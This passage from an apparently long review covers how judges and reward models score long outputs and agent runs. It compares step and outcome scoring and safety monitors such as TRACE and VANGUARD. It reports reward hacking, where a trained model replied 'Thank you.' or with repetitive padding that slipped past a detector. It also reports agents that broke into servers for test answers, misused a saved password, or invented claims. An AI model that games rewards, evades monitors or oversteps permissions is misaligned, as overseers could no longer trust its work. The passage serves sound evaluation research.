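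The minimum step score has the opposite weakness, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. A model can therefore protect its score by writing less. When Cheng and colleagues trained with the minimum and no final-answer rewards, the step reward rose and answer accuracy fell sharply after 270 updates in the run they describe. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even though no solution followed.

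An empty reply, or one that only thinks about the problem, omits the solution but may contain no wrong steps. These are cross-segment failures, and they became more common because the model was trained to get higher step rewards. This is the most direct evidence that optimising segment scores can cause such failures. The evidence comes from mathematics, where checking the final answer immediately reveals that the solution is missing. A report that leaves out a risk section gets no similar check unless someone adds one.

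Another change in the calculation pushed the model towards a single enormous step. The researchers had first subtracted the average reward of the other responses at every step to decide whether a response was better than average. A response with more steps therefore had more subtracted, even if its total reward was the same. They removed this bias by subtracting a baseline for each token, scaled by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

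Checking final answers did not always prevent padding. Long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers appeared at update 361 of a run that used the minimum rule, some final-answer rewards and doubled step rewards, and training collapsed by update 365. The answer checker accepted these responses, and the PRM had not learned to penalise repetition, since each repeated step can be correct by itself. Withholding the final-answer reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

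The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* also describes repetition that appeared late in training and a penalty added for it. For agents, a judge with the effort bias that Wang and colleagues observed could reward unnecessary tool calls in the same way. None of these studies varied only the number of useless steps, so they don't show how much padding each aggregation rule would produce.

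## Judges of long agent runs

An agent's trajectory can contain hundreds of actions, so a judge uses the least compute when it reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Such a judge cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. But it may still flag the run for an unrelated reason, and a simple count of flagged runs would include that flag as a detection of the fault.

### Faulty runs with the same reply

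Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this effect with a simulated customer-support desk. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check that the customer is eligible. It must then refund the authorised amount, or pass the case on if no refund is due, and write a reply containing only claims that the records support. The payment tool issues refunds even if the agent skips the checks.

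The test set has 400 runs. In 100 of them, a fixed script follows the procedure correctly. Each of the other 300 is a copy of a correct run, its clean twin, with one change. Four kinds of change leave the reply exactly as it was:

- The agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.
- It requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist.
- It issues a refund without checking eligibility.
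- It refunds an amount that nobody authorised.

In the remaining faulty runs, the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds an invented promise to its reply. Each of the six faults occurs in 50 runs.

The judge was Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so when the judge was given only the request and the reply, it received the same text for a faulty run and the matching clean run. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. The rates differed because some faults can occur only in certain situations. The judge tended to flag replies that announced a full refund, including 13 of 17 correct ones, which made faults confined to refund cases seem easier to find.

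Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

Paired discrimination is +1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and none of the twins, and 0 for a judge that cannot tell them apart. Llama 3.1 8B was given all the steps and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

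The table compares the reply-only judge with the same Qwen2.5 model when it saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step.

| Fault | Reply only: faulty runs flagged | Reply only: paired discrimination | Every step: faulty runs flagged | Every step: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four faults that leave the reply unchanged | 55% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
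| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

Pairing also changes how well the reply-only judge seems to handle serious errors. It flagged 84% of the runs that ended with the wrong refund or without a necessary referral, and 45% of the runs in which the refund or referral was still correct. Its paired discrimination was only +0.39 for the first group and +0.05 for the second, and all of it came from early stops and invented promises.

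The zero in the table would apply to any judge that sees only the request and reply, however capable. The other figures come from a small 2024 model and are sensitive to the software that runs it. With a newer version of that software, the reply-only judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the runs for each of the four faults, and again did not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. A different outcome-only judge that compared the desk's payment records with the authorised amount would catch every wrong refund, but it would still pass a correct refund issued without an eligibility check.

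### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but the sample is small enough that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

Most of the faults the judge caught were cross-segment failures. A refund looks the same whether or not an eligibility check came before it, and a repeated order lookup is wrong only because the agent should have read the policy instead. The judge could find these faults because it could compare the whole run with a written procedure. The runs were also short, with about six steps and a single fault each.

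Invented promises also have to be checked against the rest of the run, and the judge missed most of them. It flagged all eight replies that offered a voucher as an apology but only one of the 42 with other promises. One reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three judgments didn't help, because most of the misses recurred.

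Mohammadi also showed the judge every step but asked it only about the reply, to separate the effect of what the judge sees from the effect of what it is asked. Paired discrimination on the four faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69. The judge still flagged every refund without a check and every refund of the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests with an invented product code and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

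In 60 runs with a language model as the support agent, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 artificial early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed ended after the order lookup with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same model acted as both agent and judge and the checker could not detect invented promises. They suggest that results on artificial faults may not carry over to agents' own omissions.

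### Competent work on the wrong task

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer-use agents on long recordings of people working in desktop programs, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. Each step consists of a screenshot and an action such as a click. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers created negative examples by matching a recording with the other instruction in the pair, so that it shows competent work on the wrong task.

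In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangular accent. The person in the 115-step recording draws a pentagon instead, then recolours and exports the logo as requested. Every step after the drawing looks right, but the finished logo has the wrong shape in it.

The benchmark has 1,373 items. The recording fulfils the instruction in 523 of them and doesn't in the other 850. There were originally 850 matching items too, but reviewers dropped 327 because they couldn't settle whether the work met its own instruction. So even people who have the full recording can find it hard to tell whether a long task succeeded.

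Nearly all the negatives are cross-segment failures in the formal sense, because each step would be acceptable in a run for the other instruction. The possible exceptions are recordings that also contain a flaw unrelated to the mismatch. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 99% of the recordings, whether or not they matched it.

Once a judge has the instruction, however, it can detect many of these failures from a single wrong step. Drawing the pentagon is enough to reject the logo. In a 195-step recording, the person publishes changelog content that nobody requested, and that step alone shows the fault. But an omission does not appear in any single step. Suppose one instruction asks for a report to be saved, and its partner asks for it to be saved and emailed to a client. If a judge is given the second instruction with a recording made for the first,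 it must check the whole record to know that the email was never sent.

Lù and colleagues classify the mistakes by their consequences instead. A critical mistake defeats the main purpose of the task. A bad side effect occurs when the agent achieves that purpose but causes harm or risk. A misunderstanding gets a detail wrong without harming anyone else. Each category can include both wrong and missing steps, so the results don't show whether omissions are harder to judge.

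### Searching the record or reading it whole

Lù and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model such a long record. A direct judge receives all the screenshots and actions in one prompt. A tool-using judge receives the record as files, which it can search and open selectively, as a coding agent would.

The table shows results on the harder part of the benchmark, 528 items that three other models often misjudged. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct runs the judge accepts and the share of mismatched runs it rejects, so guessing yields 50%.

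| Judge | Tools: correct runs accepted | Tools: mismatches rejected | Tools: balanced accuracy | Direct: correct runs accepted | Direct: mismatches rejected | Direct: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 85.9 | 47.2 | 66.5 |
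| Gemma 4 31B | 61.7 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points from tools, while Qwen lost 7 and Gemma lost 13. Qwen also did better without tools on the easier part (96.0% against 93.6%), so the selection of hard items doesn't explain its loss. The three models that chose those items used tools themselves, which might have made the hard part unusually difficult for judges with tools.

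How the judges searched may matter more. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30. Gemma opened one on average, which is rarely enough to check a task of more than 100 steps. The comparison also changes several things at once. The direct judges received reduced screenshots, sometimes merged four to an image, and each tool-using judge ran in software that managed its context differently. Qwen scored 71.6% with one program and 51.2% with another.

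Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors. Gemini with tools and Qwen without them both score just under 78%, but Gemini wrongly rejects about a third of the correct runs, while Qwen wrongly accepts more than a third of the mismatched ones. Selecting training examples by these verdicts would discard good runs with Gemini and let in bad ones with Qwen.

A judge searches best when it has something specific to look for. The word "triangular" in an instruction gives it a shape to check, but no instruction lists everything the agent shouldn't do. GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 78% of the critical mistakes but only 24% of the bad side effects, and the other tool-using judges identified at most 12% of the side effects. A judge gets no credit here if it rejects the run but names the wrong category, which explains some of these errors. In other cases the judge missed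 the problem altogether, as when Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the person posted an update to a channel for the entire staff, which the instruction had not requested.

On AgentHorizon, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, close to chance. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller penalty for omitting earlier screenshots in 931 phone-agent runs. Judges that saw only the final screenshot were right in 80.5% to 85.5% of runs, and sampling up to 48 screenshots from the whole run added 2.4 to 7.0 points. The failures in these runs are the agents' own and may often leave a visibly unfinished screen, whereas nearly every AgentHorizon recording ends with finished work.

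In the same phone tests, a method that split each task into subgoals and checked them one at a time was less accurate than one simple prompt about the whole run (78.1% versus 90.8%, with GPT-5-mini as the judge). The methods also differed in their instructions and in how they selected screenshots, so the lower accuracy may not be due to splitting the task.

### A label for every step

Judging only the outcome can also miss an agent that reaches the right result in an unacceptable way, as the newspaper's agent did with the editor's password. This problem becomes more serious as agents become more capable. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to an incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into another company's servers to get the answers to a test. They also want to distinguish an agent that fails at the first subgoal from one that fails at the ninth, which a check of the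 final file can't do if neither agent produces one.

Their benchmark has 305 computer tasks with an average of nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. The labelled runs average 55 steps. For every step, an annotator records which subgoal the agent is working on, whether it is feasible in that environment, whether the step makes progress and whether it completes the subgoal. A subgoal counts as complete if at least one step completes it:

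task score = number of subgoals completed by some step / total number of subgoals

The table compares the annotators' labels with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best LLM judge, and those of a second person who had not seen the annotators' labels. The step figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the "yes" and "no" labels. A later label for a step counts only if the earlier ones are right. The subgoal figures are the share of subgoals given the same final status. The task figures are 100 minus the average difference between the two task scores, in percentage points.

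| Level | Label | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Subgoal targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step | Feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step | Makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step | Completes subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoal | Completed or not | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task | Share of subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The judge's labels agree with human labels on what the agent completed, but much less on whether a subgoal was possible or a step was useful. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. Much of this disagreement disappears at the higher levels, because impossible and abandoned subgoals both count as incomplete there.

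High agreement on subgoals doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict on the whole task. OSWorld-Pro ranks agents by the share of tasks in which they complete every feasible subgoal. If the judge's errors were independent, 94.1% agreement per subgoal would mean it judged all nine subgoals correctly in only 58% of tasks (0.941⁹). Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the true share is likely higher, but the table doesn't report agreement on this all-or-nothing verdict at any of its three levels.

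The form also limits which failures can count, because steps that serve no subgoal don't change the task score. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, but it could still get full marks for completing every subgoal. An agent that did everything it was asked would also lose no points for sending an unrequested message to the entire staff.

The judge can also miss damage to earlier work. If an agent switches a program from euros to cents and breaks a function it wrote earlier, the subgoal of writing that function is still marked complete. Each step can target only the current subgoal or one that directly follows it, so the judge can't record on the form that an earlier subgoal is now broken. A test of the finished program would catch this.

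The judge labels each step separately but reads the whole run in one pass. Wang and colleagues first asked a separate question for each combination of step and subgoal, which would mean about 500 questions for a typical run. They then tried one step at a time, telling the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. Finally, they put everything into one prompt, which saved time and avoided repeated calls. They don't say that it improved accuracy, and only the GPT-5.6 models could accept so many screenshots at once.

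### How safety benchmarks label unsafe runs

Safety researchers face the same choice between labelling steps and labelling runs. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels both. Its runs involve no attack, and the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes in settings such as banking and travel booking. In one run, the lookup of a hotel's address fails, but the agent gives the user an address anyway. Other kinds of mistake include booking a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison, or saying an email was sent when the email tool had returned an error.

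HINTBench has 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. Most are synthetic, and a program inserted one to three mistakes into each synthetic risky run. The 430 risky runs contain 978 risky steps, or about 2.3 per run. Each marked step has a fault of its own, so the danger does not typically come from a combination of harmless steps, but finding the fault may require context. For example, a second payment of the same invoice looks just like the first and is wrong only because the invoice was already paid. HINTBench classifies mistakes by cause, such as exceeding the user's instructions or losing track of what has been done, so it does not separate mistakes that require context from those visible in a single step.

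Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train their detector on one label per run, safe or unsafe. They distinguish three patterns of evidence: sparse, with a few risky steps among many harmless ones; delayed, with consequences appearing long after the cause; and compositional, with individually harmless steps that are unsafe together. Only compositional evidence necessarily involves a cross-segment failure. In one of their examples, exaggerated claims about a product's effects, misleading advertising and distribution to consumers are unsafe only in combination. A single label for the run can record such a failure without attributing it to any one step, but it doesn't identify the steps a reviewer should check.

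Labels can also describe what is known partway through a run. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divided simulated runs at important decisions and had GPT-5.5 label the opening, the part of the run before each decision. An opening is unsafe if it already gives enough evidence that harm will follow, potentially unsafe if it shows some risk without clear harmful intent, and otherwise safe. Of 75,180 openings, it labelled 45% safe, 25% unsafe and 30% potentially unsafe. These percentages reflect the balance of the training data, so they are little guide to how often agents run into danger.

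Their opening example is a cross-segment failure with no attacker. An agent sets up a program that calculates lighting for a video game, and the program depends on a particular version of the graphics driver. Later, for an unrelated task, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which is reasonable for that task but would break the lighting program. A judge can stop the update in time only if it has a record of the earlier setup, because nothing in the update alone indicates a problem.

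### Detecting an unsafe run and finding the unsafe step

On HINTBench, language models were much better at recognising an unsafe run than at finding the steps that made it unsafe. The figures below are F1 scores on the synthetic runs. A predicted step counts as correct if it is within three steps of the marked one.

| Judge | Safe or unsafe run | Risky steps | Risky steps and broad cause | Risky steps and exact cause |
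|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |

People lost little accuracy when they had to find the risky steps, while the models lost 16 to 24 points even with the generous margin. A model may detect that something went wrong without locating it, or correctly flag a run for the wrong reason. It can also judge the run correctly after finding only one of three mistakes, which would still leave two errors in the step score.

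Unsafe runs were also easier to flag when judges saw them whole. GPT-5.5 flagged 85.5% of the complete unsafe runs, but only 45.0% when each run ended right after its first risky action. That 45.0% was still the highest share among the general models with detailed results. The shortened runs already included the first mistake, so the later steps must have made the danger easier to recognise, either by showing the mistake's consequences or by adding further mistakes. A judge that waits for the whole run gets this extra evidence, but possibly too late to prevent the harm.

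The paired test from the support desk would be useful here too. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, a specialised safety model, classified 73.3% of the 536 synthetic runs correctly. But 400 of those runs are unsafe, so a judge that flagged every run would score 74.6%. The model labelled only 7% of the safe runs as safe.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a detector works better if it considers the full run before deciding what matters. The detector, TRACE, first condenses the whole run into 16 learned vectors meant to capture evidence of risk. A second model then reads this summary and the original run and gives one verdict. They mainly compared TRACE with MAGE, which updates a limited text memory as the run unfolds and may discard an early clue before its importance is clear.

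With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE was 91.6% accurate on ASSEBench, a collection of agent runs, against 83.1% for MAGE. On R-Judge, TRACE led by only 93.4% to 92.6%. R-Judge runs average five steps, so a running memory can lose little information. On LongSafety, which varies the amount of context, TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76% as the context grew past 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%.

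These results favour judging the run as a whole over deciding along the way what to remember. They don't compare whole-run detection with separate step scores, because none of the rival methods scores each step alone. TRACE also makes mistakes on risks that are visible in one step, since seeing the whole run doesn't help when the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise a danger. When a user asked an agent to speed up an assembly line, the agent raised the setting from 5 to 8 without any safety check. The benchmark labels this unsafe, but TRACE classified it as safe.

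Xiong and colleagues trained a guard called VANGUARD to monitor agents as they work. At each step it reads the run so far, writes a short forecast, and uses it to decide whether to stop the agent. On LPS-Bench, a test of planning in long computer tasks, the harmful outcome occurred in 7.5% of cases with VANGUARD, in 32% to 50% with four other models that monitored each step, and in 84% with no guard.

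Those models were also trained differently, so the fairer comparison is with a version of VANGUARD that makes no forecast, which had a rate of 21.1%. This supports the use of forecasts, but the LPS-Bench figures measure only harm, and a guard that stopped every run would score a perfect 0%. AgentDojo, another of the benchmarks, also tests for unnecessary stops. On AgentDojo, forecasting lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.2% to 5.4% and raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 52.6% to 68.0%, the same as with no guard.

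### Which failures each judge catches

| What the judge assesses | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply or end state | A wrong result that shows there | Skipped checks, improper methods, side effects elsewhere |
| Each step, with the run so far in view | Forbidden actions, exceeded totals, conflicts with earlier work | Required actions that never happen, harm that only later steps reveal |
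| A list of subgoals | Missing parts of the task | Unrequested actions, later damage to completed work |
| The whole run, in one verdict | In principle, any failure the record shows | In tests, side effects, invented promises and early stops that sound final |

No study has isolated cross-segment failures in long agent runs. The support-desk experiment comes closest, because most of its faults involve the relation between steps and each faulty run is paired with a matching run without the fault. But the runs are short, and even the judge that checked each step could see the whole run. No one tested that judge on single steps alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much its success depended on seeing the other steps.

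AgentHorizon's runs are long enough, but it doesn't separate failures that a single step reveals from those that appear only across the whole run, such as an email that was never sent. Hong and colleagues sorted 500 LongSafety items by whether the evidence was sparse, delayed or compositional. However, those items come from a test of long contexts, divided into passages of about 100 words, rather than from agent runs. The methods they compare also all judge more than one passage at a time, so the comparison doesn't show what judging each passage alone would miss.

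The missing experiment would pair each long run that contains a fault with a matching fault-free run, and sort the faults by whether a judge that knows the task could detect them from any single step. The same model would then judge each run in three ways: one step at a time, one step at a time with the earlier steps in view, and as a whole. Measuring how well it distinguishes the faulty run from the fault-free one, for each kind of fault, would show whether a wider view helps it find failures between steps or only makes it flag more runs, faulty or not. AgentHorizon's paired recordings could supply some of the data if annotators marked which mismatches are detectable from a single step.

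## Ways to score both the parts and the whole

Scoring can miss a failure because the judge sees too little of the output, is asked the wrong question or doesn't record the failure, or because combining the scores hides it. Fixing one of these problems rarely fixes the others.

### Widening the view

If a judge scores each segment in isolation, the simplest fix is to keep the segment scores but give the judge the rest of the output as context. Focus-sentence prompting does this, as does Zhang and colleagues' judge, which considers later steps.

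Some training systems score actions with much less context. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents while people are using them, so its judge scores each action soon after it happens. The judge receives only the action and the next state, such as a tool's output or the user's reply. That is enough to show that a command failed, but not that the agent has paid the same invoice twice.

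A designer can also choose which records each check receives. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses small programs that compare cited passages with their sources, rerun tests on recorded versions of code and recompute arithmetic. Each program receives the records it needs, which may come from earlier steps. For example, a budget check could receive every purchase so far and nothing else. It would catch an overrun, but only if someone had thought to write it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their checks cover single turns.

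A wider view makes a fault detectable, but the judge may still not penalise it, as the mixed-document experiment showed.

### Asking about the whole

Evaluators can ask a separate question about the complete output. *GRAFT* (2025), which describes a system for translating documents, had human raters judge "discourse awareness", or how well a translation holds together, separately from its general quality. Direct questions can work well. In Kim and colleagues' control, readers picked the consistent passage in 87.3% of pairs. But asking about consistency won't catch a merger report that consistently ignores the risks. Evaluators would also need to ask whether the report covers everything the company requested.

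Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, have a language model write such questions for each task. Their agents fix reported bugs in software. For each bug, the model writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as which files the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, how many steps it should need and whether it avoids repeating useless tests. A judge then gives the finished trajectory a score q between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and a weighted sum gives the total:

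s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

Han and colleagues call the judge a process reward model, but during training it scores complete trajectories instead of individual steps. This lets it penalise patterns that no single step shows, such as running the same test five times without changing the code.

The table shows the share of 500 software issues that agents of two sizes resolved, with and without each main part of the method.

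| Change | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating shortened solutions instead of raw ones | 33.6% → 37.8% | 56.4% → 59.2% |
| Training on tests and the rubric instead of tests alone | 36.2% → 38.9% | 61.1% → 63.5% |
| Using the rubric to choose each action, instead of making one unguided attempt | 38.9% → 40.7% | 63.5% → 71.2% |

Agents trained with the rubric in their reward solved about 12 to 14 more issues and generated about a tenth less text. The gain is modest, and because the benchmark measures success by running tests, the ablation doesn't show whether the rubric caught failures that the tests miss. A rubric can also penalise a good repair in an unexpected file, and it misses any fault that its criteria don't cover.

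In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to score unfinished coding runs. The scores ranked only about 60 to 65% of pairs in the same order as the tests. Some disagreement is unavoidable when the judge doesn't know how a run will end. Coarse criteria also produce ties, because many runs satisfy all of them. With one existing rubric method, several runs tied for the highest score on 57% of tasks for one agent and 89% for another. Yao and colleagues reduce such ties by generating extra criteria from the differences between the tied runs.

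### Giving missing parts a place in the record

A separate field for the whole document would let an annotator report an inconsistency without blaming one segment, although Kim and colleagues note that early whole-document scores had low agreement. A separate field still has an advantage over adding document-level judgments to an existing score. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) found that different protocols gave contradictory rankings of the same translation systems. They attribute this to combining several qualities into one number, which inevitably favours some of them. Their annotators score accuracy and fluency separately, and the researchers can still average the two afterwards.

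Omissions need to be recorded differently, because a missing sentence has no segment of its own. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) removed one or two sentences from translations and found that MetricX was not very sensitive to the loss, even when the whole text fitted within its length limit.

SEGALE checks a translation for missing and added parts before scoring it. It splits the source and the translation into sentences and matches them by meaning, allowing several short sentences to match one long one. An existing metric such as COMET then scores each match, and any unmatched sentence receives the worst possible score. SEGALE reports the average score together with the share of unmatched sentences, so readers can see an omission that may have little effect on the average.

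The difficult part is deciding when to leave a sentence unmatched. The matching program applies a penalty for each unmatched sentence. If the penalty is too high, unrelated sentences get matched, and if it is too low, good translations go unmatched. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps. When the share of unmatched sentences jumps, or the remaining matches look suspiciously close, it returns to the previous penalty.

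Wang and colleagues tested this on translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. In two test sets, they removed 10% of the sentences from one side, and in another they merged some neighbouring source sentences. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between human scores and document scores from COMET, using the correct matches, SEGALE or an older tool called mwerSegmenter.

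| Test set | Correct matches | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter | Unmatched: actual | Unmatched: SEGALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Translation has extra sentences | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 10% | 11.2% |
| Translation lacks sentences | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 10% | 5.8% |
| Source sentences merged | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0% | 1.2% |

SEGALE does almost as well as the correct matches, and its advantage over the older tool is largest when sentences are missing. Even then, it reports only 5.8% of sentences as unmatched instead of 10%. The correlations for missing and extra sentences are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers gave each affected sentence the worst possible human score, which puts the same penalty on both sides of the comparison.

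They then had seven open language models translate a Chinese book in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For most models, quality dropped sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the share of unmatched sentences rose. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM wrote summaries instead of translations. Qwen2.5-72B was much more stable and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current translation quality.

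SEGALE finds omissions because the source shows what the translation should contain. Checking the merger report for omissions would take a list of required topics in place of the source. SEGALE also misses inconsistency, since each sentence with a changed name still has a good match. Wang and colleagues did not test it on translations that reorder content.

### Adding step scores or making them conditional

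Averaging scores over segments instead of documents can change a ranking. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a translation evaluation in which each spoken document counted as one segment, while a software document could contribute up to 37. Human-corrected machine translation came eighth when the researchers averaged over segments and second when they averaged over documents. Averaging over segments gives more weight to documents with more segments, and neither method can recover a fault that the scores leave out.

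Training an agent often requires combining step scores with the outcome. OpenClaw-RL adds them. The judge votes m times on the same step, each vote r is +1, 0 or −1, and o is the outcome of the whole run:

reward for a step = o + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m

This raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve mathematics problems, compared with training on outcomes alone. For an agent operating a computer, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.31 to 0.33.

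Xu and colleagues use a weighted sum of outcome and step checks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, their model answered 46.8% correctly before training. Training on step checks alone raised this only to 47.3%, while training on outcomes alone raised it to 57.7% and training on both raised it to 61.4%. The step checks in this comparison used annotated evidence. Without it, the combined method reached 60.2%. Step checks were therefore useful here mainly when combined with checks of the final answer.

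Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, let step scores count only if the final answer is right, a method known as gating. Their reward for solving problems with images is

R = 0.10F + 0.25A + 0.75 × A × S × (1 + 0.15C)

F is 1 if the response has the required format, and A is 1 if the answer is right. S is the share of steps whose results match those in a reference solution, and C is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. If the answer is wrong, A is 0, and this gate limits the response's score to at most 0.10, however good its steps are. Across four benchmarks, the complete method raised the average accuracy of three models by 3.6 to 4.4 points. But the method also included other kinds of training, and no experiment removed only the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. The matching rule can also deny credit to a valid solution that uses a different method.

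SWE-TRACE gives failed runs some credit, but always less than successful ones. If s is the rubric score, a run that fails the tests gets a reward of (1 − γ)s and one that passes gets γ + (1 − γ)s, where γ is between 0.5 and 1. Every passing run's reward is therefore at least 2γ − 1 higher than any failing run's.

Suppose an agent must book a train and a hotel for the same date. Run A works neatly, so its average step score is 0.9, but it books the train for 3 May and the hotel for 4 May, so its outcome is 0. Run B gets the dates right after several wasted steps, for an outcome of 1 and an average step score of 0.4. The table uses StructReward's weights of 0.25 and 0.75 for the first two rules, leaves out the terms for format and agreement, and sets γ to 0.6 for the third rule.

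| Rule | Run A | Run B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 0.25 × outcome + 0.75 × steps | 0.675 | 0.55 | A |
| Gating: 0.25 × outcome + 0.75 × outcome × steps | 0 | 0.55 | B |
| SWE-TRACE's rule | 0.36 | 0.76 | B |

With these weights, adding the scores ranks a failed run above a successful one whenever the failed run's step score is more than a third of a point higher. Giving the outcome at least half the weight would prevent this, as long as step scores stay between 0 and 1. Gating prevents it with any weights, but it gives all failed runs the same reward, so if every attempt at a hard task fails, the agent gets no information about which came closest.

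Gating can also reward a failure that the outcome check misses. In the newspaper example, suppose one run uses the editor's saved password and gets the article online. Nine of its ten steps score 1 and the misuse of the password scores 0, for an average of 0.9. Another run stops to ask for permission, so all its steps score 1 but the article isn't online. If the outcome check covers only whether the article is online, gating gives the first run 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925 and the second run 0. The judge penalized the misuse, but the outcome check outweighed that penalty. The other two rules also rank the first run higher, though they give the second some credit. For gating to rank the second run higher, the outcome check would have to cover permission too.

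Software tests have the same weakness. Han and colleagues note that incomplete tests can accept a patch that doesn't do what its users need, and under their rule such a patch outranks every patch that fails the tests. Fitting a rubric to test results can spread the problem, because a rubric that predicts those results better can also reproduce their errors. Yao and colleagues raised the agreement between their rubric scores and test results from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 new pairs by changing only the weights of the criteria.

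### What the checks cost

Suppose a document has 100 segments of 100 tokens each. A judge can read it once, score each segment with the whole document in view, or compare all 4,950 pairs of segments (100 × 99 / 2) for consistency. The table leaves out instructions and answers.

| Method | Separate prompts | Tokens of text in the prompts | Tokens to process anew with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the whole | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
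| Each segment with the whole in view | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Every pair of segments | 4,950 | 990,000 | 504,900 |

Caching stores the model's calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. If the full document comes first and the question about a particular segment comes last, the model processes the document once for all 100 questions. But if the prompt marks the segment inside the document, caching covers only the text before the mark, because the prompts differ from there on. Caching saves much less on pairs of segments, because it can reuse only the calculations for the first segment.

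Repeated passes still cost money with caching, because the model has to write 100 answers and use the stored text for each one. If stored tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, reading a 10,000-token document 100 times would cost as much as 10,000 + 99 × 1,000 = 109,000 new tokens, about 11 times the cost of reading it once.

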